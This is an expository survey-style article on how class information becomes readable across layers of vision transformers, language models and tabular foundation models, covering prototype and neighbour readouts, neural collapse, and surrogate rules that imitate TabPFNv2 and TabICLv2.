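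Intrinsic dimension can be estimated without labels, so a researcher can use its low point to choose a layer for a readout before labelling any data. This works for image GPT and the protein models, but it would be a poor guide for a network like ResNet152, in which the classes separate right at the end.

### The class token and the patches

In a vision transformer, the class token and the patch tokens can separate classes at different depths. Walmer and colleagues sorted 5,000 photographs from 50 categories into 50 clusters and measured how often a cluster contained a single category. In the supervised model, the average of the patch tokens formed pure clusters at earlier layers than the class token did. Class information seems to form in the patch tokens first and reach the class token later. In the other five models, the patch tokens' clusters were about as pure as the class token's up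 to layer 7 and less pure in the final layers.

To study parts of an image, researchers classify its patches individually. In *Analyzing Local Representations of Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Vanyan, Barseghyan and colleagues (2024) labelled the patches of 72 street photographs with categories such as road, sky and bus, then classified the patches of 30 other photographs by their nearest labelled patches. They scored each category by intersection over union. This is the number of patches that both the readout and the true labels assign to the category, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. The score is 1 for a perfect readout and 0 for one that never identifies the category correctly.

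Scores for DINO and a supervised transformer rose slowly until layer 8, levelled off, and dipped slightly in the last two layers. DINOv2, a successor to DINO trained on about a hundred times as many images, scored lower than DINO in the early layers. On the five easiest categories (road, vegetation, sky, car and building), it matched DINO only at the last layer. On the harder ones, it matched DINO at layer 10 and then scored well above it. Its score for "bus" rose from 0.059 at layer 9 to 0.729 at layer 12.

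Thirty photographs can't contain very many buses, so the exact values are uncertain, but a jump of this size is unlikely to be noise. Reading only one layer can therefore be misleading. A researcher who read DINOv2 only at layer 9 would have concluded that it hardly represents buses, or at least not in a form that a neighbour vote can use.

MAE did badly at every layer. Vanyan and colleagues attribute this to a minority of coordinates that vary enormously from patch to patch and so dominate the distances, despite carrying little information about the category. MAE's low scores here, and perhaps also on ImageNet, therefore partly result from the distance measure and don't show that its layers lack information about the classes.

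### The model's own class vectors as prototypes

All the readouts so far take their stored examples or class means from the layer under study. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) instead uses the image classifier's own head. The head contains one learned vector per class, and the model predicts the class whose vector has the largest dot product with the class token's final representation. Representations have the same number of dimensions at every layer, so these vectors can serve as prototypes for any token at any layer.

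For each token they ranked the classes by this dot product and noted how many classes came out ahead of the correct one. Their measure, class identifiability, is

$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{number of classes ranked above the correct one}}{\text{number of classes}}$$

With a thousand classes, a token scores 1 if the correct class ranks first and 0.99 if ten others rank above it. A random ranking scores about 0.5 on average. In all seven vision transformers that Vilas and colleagues tested, the average score rose from layer to layer for both the class token and the patches.

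The result for the patches is more surprising, because most of these models apply the head only to the class token during training. In a model with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, the correct class still ranked first for 61 percent of the patch tokens at the last layer. Patches showing the object reached high scores at earlier layers than background patches.

Image patches need information from one another to represent the correct class. When Vilas and colleagues stopped the patches from attending to one another, the share for which the correct class ranked first fell from 61 percent to 0.1 percent. Cutting the connection between the patches and the class token made no difference. In another test, they deleted every patch showing the object, and the correct class still ranked first for 39 percent of the remaining background patches, down from 56 percent. A patch of savannah can apparently indicate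 "zebra" with no zebra in the picture, presumably because the model has learned which backgrounds go with which animals.

This method needs no stored examples, but it is a narrower test than class means because the head's vectors fit the last layer. An earlier layer may separate the classes well along another direction, which the head's vectors would miss. Vilas and colleagues found that trained linear readouts were more accurate than the class vectors at some of the inner layers. A low score at a middle layer could therefore mean that the classes are still mixed, or that they are already separate but not yet in a form the head can use. Research on language models has distinguished these two cases.

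### Language models separate classes before they can name them

Language models trained on class labels show much the same pattern as the image classifiers. Ben-Shaul and Dekel fine-tuned BERT, a transformer first trained to fill in missing words, on several two-class tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or whether two sentences mean the same thing. The nearest class mean agreed with the model's final output more often at deeper layers. But on one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, BERT was correct on only 55 percent of test inputs after fine-tuning, so its deeper layers approached a decision that was often wrong.

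Without fine-tuning, the last layer loses its advantage. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) compared the layers of various language models on 32 tasks that use the model's representation of a text, and intermediate layers consistently did better than the last. The explanation for BEiT and image GPT would also fit here. The last layer of a model that predicts words has to favour particular words, and two texts on the same subject can easily continue with different words.

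The clearest evidence on how separation relates to output comes from classification by example. The prompt contains a few labelled cases followed by a new one, such as "I like this movie. Sentiment:", which the model should continue with "positive". Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, measured the separability and alignment of the last token's representation at every layer. Separability is the accuracy of a linear readout trained on some of these representations and tested on others. Alignment describes how well the separation matches the model's output vectors. The output layer has one such vector for every word in the vocabulary, and the model predicts the word whose vector has the largest dot product with the final representation.

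Write $E_A$ and $E_B$ for the output vectors of the two label words. The model prefers word A to word B exactly when

$$(E_A - E_B) \cdot h > 0$$

so the only thing that counts for this choice is where $h$ lies along the direction $E_A - E_B$. Suppose that all positive reviews sit at (1, 0), all negative ones at (−1, 0), and that $E_A - E_B$ is (0, 1). Any of the three readouts would separate the two classes without error. The dot product, however, is 0 for every review, so the model has no basis for choosing between the words. If the representations rotate by a quarter turn, the classes are exactly as far apart as before and the model gets every review right. Yang and colleagues prove the general version: the best possible linear separation is an upper limit on the model's accuracy, and the model reaches the limit when the separating direction lines up with the difference between the output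 vectors and no other word scores higher.

They applied this to seven models from the Llama and Gemma families, using six datasets and eight examples in the prompt. In Llama2-70B, separability rises quickly in the early layers and then stays level. Alignment stays low in those early layers, then rises sharply. On film reviews, the main directions of variation at layer 20 corresponded to irrelevant words, but at layer 21 "negative" was the second most likely word. This switch comes about a quarter of the way through the model's 80 layers. In the layers just after it, the relevant direction is still obscured by other content. Keeping only the ten directions with the most variation improved the accuracy of the words read from these layers by more than 10 percent.

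Examples in the prompt do little to separate the classes. Without any examples, a linear readout separated the classes almost as well, although the model's own accuracy was about 80 percentage points lower. Increasing the number of examples from 4 to 24 improved alignment but barely changed separability. The examples evidently help the model mainly by showing it which words to use for a distinction its representations already contain.

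Yang and colleagues supported this by switching off attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention step of each layer. Previous-token heads attend mainly to the token just before the current one. Induction heads find earlier occurrences of the current token in the prompt and copy what came next, which in these prompts is a label. The model's normal accuracy was 81 percent. Switching off the 10 percent of heads that behaved most like previous-token heads lowered it to 33 percent and substantially reduced separability. Switching off the same number of induction heads lowered accuracy to 2.5 percent but left separability largely intact, and switching off random heads had almost no effect. Because 2.5 percent is far worse than guessing among the labels, the model without its induction heads must mostly produce words that are not labels, although a readout would still find the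 classes well separated.

In *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) repeated the layer-by-layer measurements on the 32-layer Llama-3-8B, using film reviews, news topics and question types. Separability again peaked in the early to middle layers, and alignment sharpened only in the last ones. The same order has now appeared in several models and tasks, though the depth of the switch varies. Both studies used trained linear readouts. A prototype readout is more restrictive because it relies on class means, so it might succeed only at a later layer of the same models, but neither study tested this.

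In another experiment, Choraria and colleagues computed how the examples in the prompt change the representation of the last token, averaged this change over many film reviews, and added the resulting vector to the representation of each review presented without examples. With the best choice of layers and strength, the output vectors then gave the right label for about 86 percent of reviews, compared with about 95 percent for the model with real examples. Adding the same vector to every point doesn't change the distances between them. A neighbour vote or a prototype readout based on Euclidean distance would therefore give the same answers before and after the change, even though the change enables the model to name the class.

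## Why can class averages stand in for a trained classifier?

Class averages can stand in for a trained classifier because training often makes the two agree. When a classifier keeps training after it gets every training example right, the representations of each class gather around their average, and the head's weights for that class come to point in the same direction as the average. The head and the nearest-mean rule then choose the same class. Large pretrained models usually don't reach this state, yet class averages often classify their representations nearly as well as a trained readout does. A 2026 theory explains this by the directions in which the examples of a class vary.

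### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of convolutional network on seven image datasets and continued well after the training error had reached zero. The loss can still fall in this phase, because the network can become more confident in answers that are already correct. Four changes took place in the last layer, which they called neural collapse:

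- The variation within each class shrinks towards zero, so the training examples of a class end up at almost the same point.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, approach equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible.
- The head's weight vectors become proportional to these centred class means.
- The head's choice of class converges to that of the nearest-mean rule.

With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two centred class means approaches $-1/(C-1)$. The means end up 120 degrees apart for three classes and just over 90 degrees apart for a thousand. Papyan and colleagues checked the last of the four changes on test images, using class means from the training images. The share of test images on which the trained classifier and the nearest-class-mean rule disagreed fell towards zero as training went on.

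### Why the two rules then agree

Let $\mu_G$ be the average of all class means, and write $m_c = \mu_c - \mu_G$ for the centred mean of class $c$ and $g = h - \mu_G$ for the centred query. Shifting every point by the same amount leaves all distances unchanged, so the prototype readout's linear score becomes

$$m_c \cdot g - \tfrac{1}{2}\|m_c\|^2$$

If the centred means all have the same length, the last term is the same for every class and doesn't affect the ranking, so the nearest-mean rule picks the class with the largest $m_c \cdot g$.

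The head computes $w_c \cdot h + b_c$. Suppose its weights are proportional to the centred means, $w_c = \alpha m_c$ with $\alpha > 0$. Since $h = g + \mu_G$,

$$w_c \cdot h + b_c = \alpha\, m_c \cdot g + (\alpha\, m_c \cdot \mu_G + b_c)$$

If the bracket is the same for every class, the head also picks the class with the largest $m_c \cdot g$. This happens when the common centre is the origin and the biases are equal. Otherwise the biases have to cancel the shift. Papyan and colleagues prove that, on fully collapsed representations, the linear head with the smallest squared error has biases that cancel the shift and weights proportional to the centred means. They also prove that training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, on such representations approaches a head for which the two rules agree.

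The equal lengths matter because, without suitable biases, a head whose weights equal the class means favours classes with long means. Suppose three class means lie on a line at 3, −1 and −2, so that their average is 0, and the query is at −1.2. The nearest mean is −1, but such a head with no biases gives the three classes scores of −3.6, 1.2 and 2.4, so it picks the class at −2.

The derivation holds for any query, so both rules will pick the same class for a test image even if it has not collapsed and lies far from its class mean, though that class may be wrong. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse on the training images can fail to carry over to test images, and that in several settings more collapse in training went with worse test performance.

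### Does training always lead to collapse?

*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that, with a penalty on large weights, a transformer has the lowest possible loss when it is approximately collapsed, and that the approximation improves with depth. But training may not find this solution. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) points out that when the penalty covers only the head, training can drive the loss towards zero without collapse by enlarging the representations and shrinking the head's weights.

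Whether a trained classifier's weights match the class means also depends on the training algorithm. In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared several algorithms across about 3,900 training runs, mostly on small convolutional networks. The algorithms included Adam and AdamW, which differ in how they apply weight decay, the steady shrinking of weights during training. To check for collapse, they tested whether the classifier's weight vectors add up to zero. Centred class means do, so weight vectors proportional to them must as well. With AdamW, a common choice for training transformers, the weight vectors did not add up to zero. In the AdamW run whose weights came closest to the class means, the representations had collapsed about as tightly as with any other algorithm, but the weights were still clearly misaligned with the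 means.

The head and the nearest-mean rule still agreed whenever training accuracy approached 100 percent, whether or not the other three changes had happened. So agreement doesn't require proportional weights and equal lengths, though they are enough to produce it. This is not very surprising on training inputs, because the head already classifies nearly all of them correctly, and agreement only means that the nearest-mean rule does too. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that a network has collapsed. Zhao and colleagues' preliminary runs with small vision transformers largely fit their other results.

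### Collapse before the last layer

Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, looked for the same changes in earlier layers. They trained a fully connected network and two convolutional networks on five image datasets and found some collapse in most layers, usually more in deeper ones. Variation within classes shrank mainly in the early layers and then levelled off, while the angles between class means kept widening through to the last layer. Agreement between the nearest-mean rule and the network's output levelled off later than the variation did, perhaps because the widening angles were still improving it.

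On handwritten digits and house numbers, the rule matched the network's output on all training images well before the last layer. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred categories, it did so only in the final layers. Within-class variation on CIFAR-100 did not shrink significantly during training, which again suggests that the two rules can agree without full collapse. These measurements use only training images, so they cannot show how early the classes of new images separate.

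In *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022) define a network's effective depth as the first layer at which the nearest-mean rule misclassifies no more than a chosen share $\epsilon$ of the training inputs. They trained convolutional networks of different depths on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. In every network with at least eight hidden layers, the rule classified nearly all training images correctly from the eighth layer onwards, and adding layers hardly changed the effective depth.

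Mislabelled training data raised the effective depth. For a ten-layer network trained on handwritten digits, with $\epsilon$ at 1 percent, it was 5 with correct labels and 10 when 2 percent of the labels were random. The effect was much smaller in a wider network on CIFAR-10, where making 10 or 25 percent of the labels random only raised the effective depth from 5 to 6, with $\epsilon$ at 2 percent.

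Both networks separated their training classes in the last layer even when some labels were random, so separation there does not show that a network has learned anything that carries over to new inputs. Galanti and colleagues also noticed that the nearest-mean rule at intermediate layers tended to be more robust to corrupted labels than the network itself. This is probably partly because a few wrong labels have little effect on a class average.

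### Why pretrained models need another account

Neural collapse describes networks trained on the classes in question until they make no training errors. A model like DINO never sees class labels during pretraining, so nothing in its training directly pushes all pictures of a leopard towards one point. Language models learn to predict particular words, but their representations still vary a great deal within each word's class.

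Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, argue that only some of this variation matters. When the nearest-mean rule compares two classes, the boundary lies halfway between their means, at right angles to the line joining them. Movement along that line can carry an example across the boundary, but movement at right angles to it cannot. Their measure for classes $i$ and $j$ is

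$$\tilde V_{ij} = \frac{\text{variance of class } i \text{ along the line between the means}}{\text{squared distance between the means}}$$

Suppose two class means are 10 apart, and each class has a standard deviation of 1 along the line between them and 5 in each of 100 other directions. The total variance of a class is 2,501, about 25 times the squared distance between the means, but $\tilde V_{ij}$, which uses only the variance along that line, is 0.01. With exact class means, the chance of choosing the wrong class is at most four times this measure, or 4 percent, whatever the shape of the distribution. For a normal distribution it is far lower, because an example is misclassified only if it lies more than five standard deviations from its class mean toward the other mean.

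Luthra and colleagues found that this measure fell sharply during pretraining in a range of models trained without labels, even when total variation within classes stayed large. Variation in the other directions still matters when labelled examples are scarce, because it makes the estimated class means less accurate.

### What if examples varied in random directions?

Avidan and colleagues extend this idea to choices among hundreds of classes. They standardise every coordinate to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then score each class by the dot product of the example with the class mean, scaled to unit length. They measure a class's spread by its radius $R$, the typical distance of its examples from the class mean divided by the length of that mean. At $R = 1.5$, a typical example is 1.5 times as far from its class mean as that mean is from the origin.

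Their starting point is a deliberately simple model in which the class means, and the examples' deviations from them, point in random directions. For $P$ classes in $N$ dimensions, the readout's accuracy is then

$$\text{Acc} = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\Phi^{P-1}\!\left(\frac{Rz + \sqrt{N}}{\sqrt{R^2+1}}\right)\right]$$

The numerator is the example's score for its own class, which averages $\sqrt{N}$ and varies with $z$, a standard normal random number. The score for any rival class averages zero, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{R^2+1}$. The $R^2$ comes from the example's own deviation and the 1 from chance overlap between class means. $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal number falls below a given value, and here it gives the probability that one rival scores lower than the true class. Raising it to the power $P-1$ gives the probability that all rivals score lower, and $\mathbb{E}_z$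 averages over examples.

DINOv3 7B, a large vision transformer trained without labels, has 4,096 numbers per representation. On the thousand classes of ImageNet, its average radius is 1.5. The fraction in the formula becomes

$$\frac{1.5z + 64}{\sqrt{3.25}} \approx 35.5 + 0.83z$$

A competing class would have to score about 35 standard deviations above its average to win, so the predicted accuracy is practically 100 percent, but the observed accuracy was 85.5 percent. Under the formula, errors become noticeable only at a radius of around 20, but the actual radii ranged from 0.4 to 4.3.

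The radius of a class cannot explain the errors either. Among 89 classes with radii between 1.2 and 1.3, accuracy ranged from 61.8 to 99.6 percent. Better models do not necessarily have tighter classes. In the Qwen3 family of language models, the readout's accuracy rose from 41 to 57 percent between the smallest and the largest model, while the average radius grew from 1.98 to 2.20.

### The rotation test

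The formula fails because real deviations do not point in random directions. Avidan and colleagues showed this by splitting each representation into its class mean $c_k$ and its deviation $\delta x$, then turning the deviations of each class with a random rotation $O_k$:

$$x = c_k + \delta x \quad\longrightarrow\quad x' = c_k + O_k\,\delta x$$

Rotating the examples of each class about their mean preserves the class means, the radius of every class and the distances between examples of the same class. It breaks only the link between the examples' deviations from their class mean and the directions of the class means. After this rotation, accuracy on DINOv3 7B rose from 85.5 to 100 percent, and average accuracy was at least 99.9 percent in each of the twelve vision, audio and language models with reported results. Also rotating whole classes about the origin, which scrambles the relations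 between class means, made very little further difference.

After a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the spread of a class along any given direction is typically about 0.016 of its total spread. Before the rotation, the spread towards the most troublesome rival class averaged 0.12 of the total, nearly eight times as much. For example, pictures of leopards vary strongly in the direction of the average snow leopard, so some score higher as snow leopards than as leopards.

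This is good evidence about where the readout's errors come from, but it doesn't provide a better classifier, because each class gets its own rotation and a researcher has to know an image's true class before rotating it. Avidan and colleagues also changed only the stored vectors and did not feed the rotated ones back into the model, so the result does not show how they would affect the model's later computation.

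Not all of the structure in the deviations is harmful. When Avidan and colleagues enlarged the deviations without limit, accuracy levelled off at 39.2 percent instead of falling to the 0.1 percent expected from guessing. In 93 percent of classes, examples varied more along their own class mean than along any other class's mean. Accuracy averaged 87.4 percent in these classes and 60.1 percent in the rest.

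### A few rivals cause most of the errors

On average, a single rival was the strongest competitor for more than half of a class's examples, and about 14 rivals covered 90 percent of them. When the readout chose only between the true class and six rivals, its accuracy came within 3 percent of its accuracy on all thousand classes. Those six must therefore account for roughly four-fifths of the errors. Many rivals look alike, such as leopard and jaguar, but others merely appear together, such as king crab and plate. The directions in which examples varied predicted the main rivals more reliably than the distances between class means did.

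The full theory replaces the random directions with measured ones. Leaving out a term for the correlation between scores, the probability of beating rival $\mu$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_\mu}\,z + \frac{1-g_\mu}{R\,\sigma_\mu}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_k$ and $\sigma_\mu$ are the shares of the class's spread that lie along its own mean and along the rival's, and $g_\mu$ is the cosine of the angle between the two means. For DINOv3 7B's hardest rivals, the average values of these quantities give about $2.0z + 3.95$, compared with $35.5 + 0.83z$ in the simple model. Averaged over $z$, the true class beats one such rival about 96 percent of the time, so a few of them can produce the observed error rate.

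Across 36 models, the theory at first predicted an average accuracy of 73.4 percent, compared with 67.2 percent observed. Extreme deviations are more common than in a normal distribution, so Avidan and colleagues multiplied all radii in each model by one fitted number, which lowered the average prediction to 67.7 percent. They fitted that number to the same accuracies, so the improved average is not independent confirmation. Within each model, predicted and observed accuracies were also correlated across classes, with an average correlation of 0.95. This is more convincing evidence, because a single number per model could hardly produce that correlation by itself.

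### How closely do averages track a trained readout?

To check that their theory applies beyond prototypes, Avidan and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a linear readout that looks for the boundaries with the widest margin between classes, on 90 percent of the examples. They tested it and the prototype readout on the rest. The table gives the support vector machine's average lead in accuracy over the prototype readout, and the correlation between the two readouts' accuracies across classes. For models that predict the next word, they used the layer where prototypes worked best, which was one to three layers before the end.

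| Models | Number of models | Trained readout's lead (percentage points) | Correlation across classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 15 | 4.7 | 0.87 |
| Audio | 3 | 8.8 | 0.82 |
| Next-word prediction | 14 | 6.3 | 0.76 |
| Masked-word prediction | 4 | 12.1 | 0.58 |

Prototypes come closest to the accuracy of a trained readout in networks trained on class labels, as neural collapse would suggest. They were slightly more accurate than the trained readout for two such vision models, but 10 points less accurate for the smallest DINOv3 transformer. The large gap for masked-word models remains unexplained.

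These accuracy figures don't show how often the two readouts choose the same class for the same input. The trained readout is also a new classifier that the researchers fitted, and many of these models have no ImageNet head of their own to compare with.

Neither theory implies that a network computes class averages. The researcher calculates them from labelled examples, which an ordinary image classifier no longer has when it classifies a new image. Its head multiplies the representation by weights learned in training, and neural collapse explains why those weights can rank the classes as the averages would. Tabular models such as TabICLv2 could more plausibly compute averages, because they receive labelled examples along with the rows they classify.

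## What do readouts show in models that learn from tables in context?

Models that classify the rows of a table can be almost equally accurate and still represent the classes differently. Biloš and colleagues compared three such models, each of which classified 85 or 86 percent of rows correctly. In TabICLv2, a nearest-neighbour vote works well from an early layer, and a prototype readout becomes as accurate in later layers. In TabPFNv2, both readouts perform poorly even at the last layer, but the attention weights of one late layer predict most of the model's answers. Mitra's results fall between those of the other two.

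Tabular foundation models learn from tables in context. A user supplies a table with labelled rows, called context rows, and unlabelled rows, called query rows. The model fills in the missing labels in one pass, without any change to its weights. With the iris dataset, for example, the context rows might be 120 flowers with four measurements and a species each, and the query rows might be 30 flowers with measurements only.

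Developers train these models beforehand on many other tables. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) explains that TabPFN's training tables are purely synthetic and come from randomly constructed causal models. *Mitra* (2025) adds tables generated by decision trees and similar methods. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on a later model in the family, TabPFNv2 was the first tabular foundation model to outperform tuned gradient-boosted trees on standard benchmarks. Such trees had long been the default method for tables. TabPFNv2's developers have since released several successors, so the results below describe an earlier generation.

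### Three designs

TabPFNv2 makes each cell of the table a token. In each of its 12 layers, a cell attends to the other cells in its column and its row. In a table of patients, the model can therefore compare one patient's blood pressure with everybody else's and combine it with that patient's age.

TabICLv2's early blocks process the columns and then merge the cells of each row into a single vector of 512 numbers. The next 12 layers, which contain about 95 percent of the model's weights, exchange information between rows. According to *TabICLv2* (2026), the labels of the context rows enter both before the row vectors form and at the start of the 12 layers. Even the vectors that enter the first of these layers therefore depend on the labels.

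Mitra has one token per cell, like TabPFNv2, but keeps each row's label in a separate slot. It also doesn't encode column order, so shuffling the columns leaves its predictions unchanged apart from rounding. TabPFNv2 has about 7 million weights, TabICLv2 about 28 million and Mitra about 76 million.

Biloš and colleagues number the layers of TabPFNv2 and the last 12 layers of TabICLv2 from 0 to 11, so layer 9 is the tenth. Their table of readouts for Mitra runs from 1 to 12.

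### Labelled examples inside the input

A tabular model receives labelled examples with every query, so each layer has a vector for every context row, and the row's label is already known. A neighbour vote can search these vectors, and a prototype readout can average them by class. To read an image classifier in the same way, a researcher first has to collect labelled pictures and run them through the model.

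*TabOmics* (2026), which introduces another tabular model, points out that a query row's representation also depends on the labels of the context rows. The same flower would get a different vector if the label column recorded its colour instead of its species. High accuracy at a layer therefore means that the model has used the context to separate this table's classes by that layer, whereas an image model represents a photograph the same way whatever classes the researcher has in mind.

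A context row's vector also contains information about the row's label, which a query row's vector lacks. The two kinds of vector may therefore not be directly comparable, which is one reason a readout can fail even when the model has the class information.

Biloš and colleagues used 49 classification datasets, 42 of them from OpenML, a public collection. The datasets have 150 to 2,000 rows, 4 to 256 columns and 2 to 10 classes, and about half have only two classes. One synthetic dataset has random labels, to check for methods that falsely appear to predict them. Biloš and colleagues usually averaged results over five or ten random splits of each table into context and query rows. All the averages below weight datasets equally, regardless of size.

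### Where the classes become readable

In TabPFNv2, class structure appears suddenly at layer 9. A linear readout's accuracy never gets much above 50 percent in layers 0 to 8, then jumps from 46.7 percent at layer 8 to 78.0 percent at layer 9. It rises slightly at layer 10 but falls to 60.2 percent by the last layer, far below the model's own 85.4 percent. The jump stayed at about 30 points when the researchers fitted the readout with penalties on large weights that varied by a factor of 10,000.

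Most of the readouts before the jump score below the 50 percent that always predicting the most common class would achieve. This suggests that what the readouts learned from the context rows did not carry over to the query rows, rather than that the early layers contain no information about the classes. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) trained a separate decoder for each layer and got good predictions from the early layers of all six of their models, including TabPFNv2.

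TabICLv2 has no such jump. The table shows how a prototype readout and a vote among the five nearest context rows perform at selected layers. The model itself predicts 86.4 percent of rows correctly.

| Layer | Neighbour-vote accuracy (%) | Neighbour vote's agreement with the model (%) | Prototype accuracy (%) | Neighbour vote's lead in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4 | 88.5 | 76.1 | 6.3 |
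| 2 | 82.7 | 89.0 | 79.0 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 83.5 | 89.6 | 81.4 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 83.2 | 89.4 | 82.3 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 83.4 | 1.3 |
| 11 | 85.6 | 93.6 | 85.4 | 0.2 |

On average, the neighbour vote is within four points of the model's accuracy at layer 0 and gains only 3.2 points over the remaining layers. Later layers do help on most tables, though. The vote was most accurate at layer 10 or 11 on 27 of the 49 datasets, and at layer 0 on only five.

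Some of the early agreement comes from the tables themselves. A neighbour vote on the raw columns is right on 77.2 percent of rows and gives the same answer as TabICLv2 on 81.7 percent. The vote and the model must therefore give the same wrong answer on at least 4.5 percent of rows, which is a third of the model's errors. By the same calculation, the vote at layer 0 repeats at least 45 percent of the model's errors, compared with the 59 percent at the last layer. The layers bring the neighbour vote closer to the model, but part of the overlap was there from the start, presumably because some rows resemble rows of another class whatever the method.

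Biloš and colleagues group Mitra with TabPFNv2 as a model whose classes become readable late and suddenly. Their figures fit this description only partly, because Mitra's linear readout peaks late but gets there gradually. On the 45 datasets that Mitra could load for this experiment, the readout's accuracy rises from 57.6 percent at layer 1 to 77.7 percent at layer 9, then falls to 67.6 percent at layer 12. More than half of the rise comes between layers 1 and 2. The prototype readout is most accurate at layer 7, with 75.1 percent, and the neighbour vote also agrees with the model most often at that layer, on 84.5 percent of rows. A second version of Mitra, trained on a different mixture of tables, starts lower but also peaks at layers 7 to 9.

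Readouts of Mitra and TabPFNv2 work better a few layers before the end than at the last layer, while readouts of TabICLv2 work best at or near the last layer. Reading only the last layer would therefore exaggerate the difference between the models.

### Neighbours work before averages do

In TabICLv2, the neighbour vote leads the prototype readout by 6.3 points at layer 0, so a query's nearest context rows often share its class even when its class average is not the closest one. By layer 11, the lead is 0.2 points, because the prototype readout improves by 9.3 points, more than the neighbour vote does. Nearest neighbours already share a class fairly consistently at the start, and the later layers arrange the rows so that one average per class works almost as well as the neighbour vote.

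This can happen when a class starts out in several separate groups, such as sevens with and without a crossbar, which later layers bring together. A class that forms a single group can also have a misleading average, for instance if it is long and thin or much more spread out than the competing class. A linear readout helps to distinguish the two cases. On the vectors that enter layer 0, it classifies 81.2 percent of rows correctly, compared with 73.5 percent for the prototype readout. Flat boundaries can therefore already separate most of the rows, but the averages put those boundaries in the wrong place. This makes stretched or unevenly spread classes a likelier explanation for most of the gap than classes split into several groups, though individual tables may well differ.

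Class averages can work even when the classes are not compact in every direction. Biloš and colleagues also measured effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which the vectors spread. In TabICLv2, it rises through about two-thirds of the 12 layers while the prototype readout keeps improving. This fits the theory of Luthra and colleagues, in which only variation along the line between two class averages can push a row over the boundary.

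The same order appears in a later model, the 24-layer TabPFN-3. In *When Does Depth Help?*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that a linear readout already separated the classes well by the third layer. But the query's similarity to its closest prototype clearly exceeded its similarity to the second closest only near the output.

### Two rules that imitate the models

Biloš and colleagues propose a surrogate rule for each model.

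**The attention vote.** For TabPFNv2, the rule uses the attention weights at layer 9. Each of the layer's six attention heads gives the context rows weights that sum to one. Write $\alpha_i^{(j)}$ for the weight that head $j$ gives to context row $i$ when it processes the query. With $H$ heads, the attention vote for class $c$ is

$$\hat{p}(c) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\sum_{i} \alpha_i^{(j)}\,\mathbf{1}[y_i = c]$$

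Suppose there is one head and three context rows. The query puts a weight of 0.45 on a row labelled "healthy" and weights of 0.30 and 0.25 on two rows labelled "ill". The vote gives "ill" a probability of 0.55, although the row with the largest weight is labelled "healthy".

This is close to Wu and colleagues' neighbour vote, which weights each neighbour in proportion to $e^{s_i/\tau}$. Attention weights have the same exponential form, but every context row takes part, and the model learns to calculate the similarity $s_i$ during training. *Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification* (2026) also compares attention to a classical statistical method that averages known outcomes, weighted by similarity. TabPFN-3's own head adds up the labels of the context rows by attention weight, so such a vote is part of the model there and not just a surrogate.

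Layer 9 is a natural layer to examine in TabPFNv2 because its attention is the most concentrated of any layer on all 49 datasets. Its attention weights have the same average entropy as an even split over about six rows, compared with about 23 rows at layer 0. Ordinary distance only partly explains the weights. Distances between the vectors at layer 8 account for about 48 percent of their variation, and distances between the raw rows for about 22 percent.

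The vote's probabilities have an average correlation of 0.89 with TabPFNv2's. The correlation falls from 0.93 on tables with two classes to 0.80 on tables with ten. Biloš and colleagues suggest that with many classes, the feed-forward networks of the last three layers perform computation that the vote leaves out. The match also depends on averaging the heads. On a table of liver patients, one head's vote has a correlation of −0.62 with the model's output, and another's has a correlation of 0.99.

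An attention vote is also the best of the tested rules for Mitra, with the same average correlation of 0.89. Layer 9 stands out less in Mitra, since the vote is about equally accurate at layers 8, 9, 10 and 12. In Mitra's second version, the vote works best at layer 12 and is almost eight points worse at layer 9. The two versions have the same architecture, so architecture alone does not determine which layer's attention predicts the answer.

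For TabICLv2, the nearest-prototype rule is the prototype readout of the last layer, with the context rows as labelled examples. It classifies 85.4 percent of rows correctly and agrees with the model on 92.2 percent.

The choice of prototypes over neighbours is debatable. At the same layer, the neighbour vote matches TabICLv2's predictions on 93.6 percent of rows, slightly more than the prototype rule does. It is also about one point more accurate than the prototype rule in each of the two earlier releases of TabICL. Biloš and colleagues prefer prototypes to a linear readout because the rule needs no training and shows how the model arranges the classes, not just that flat boundaries can separate them. But a neighbour vote needs no training either, and neither reason is evidence that the model itself uses class averages.

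### Do the rules pass their own test?

Biloš and colleagues call a surrogate rule faithful if it meets the four criteria described earlier (correlation, accuracy, kappa and an intervention). They report that the attention vote meets all four on 40 of the 49 datasets for TabPFNv2, and the prototype rule does so on 43 for TabICLv2.

According to the appendix, these counts cover only the first two criteria, a correlation of at least 0.85 and an accuracy within three points of the model's. The counts also depend somewhat on these thresholds. They fall to 32 and 38 with stricter thresholds of 0.90 and one point, and rise to 43 and 46 with looser thresholds of 0.80 and five points.

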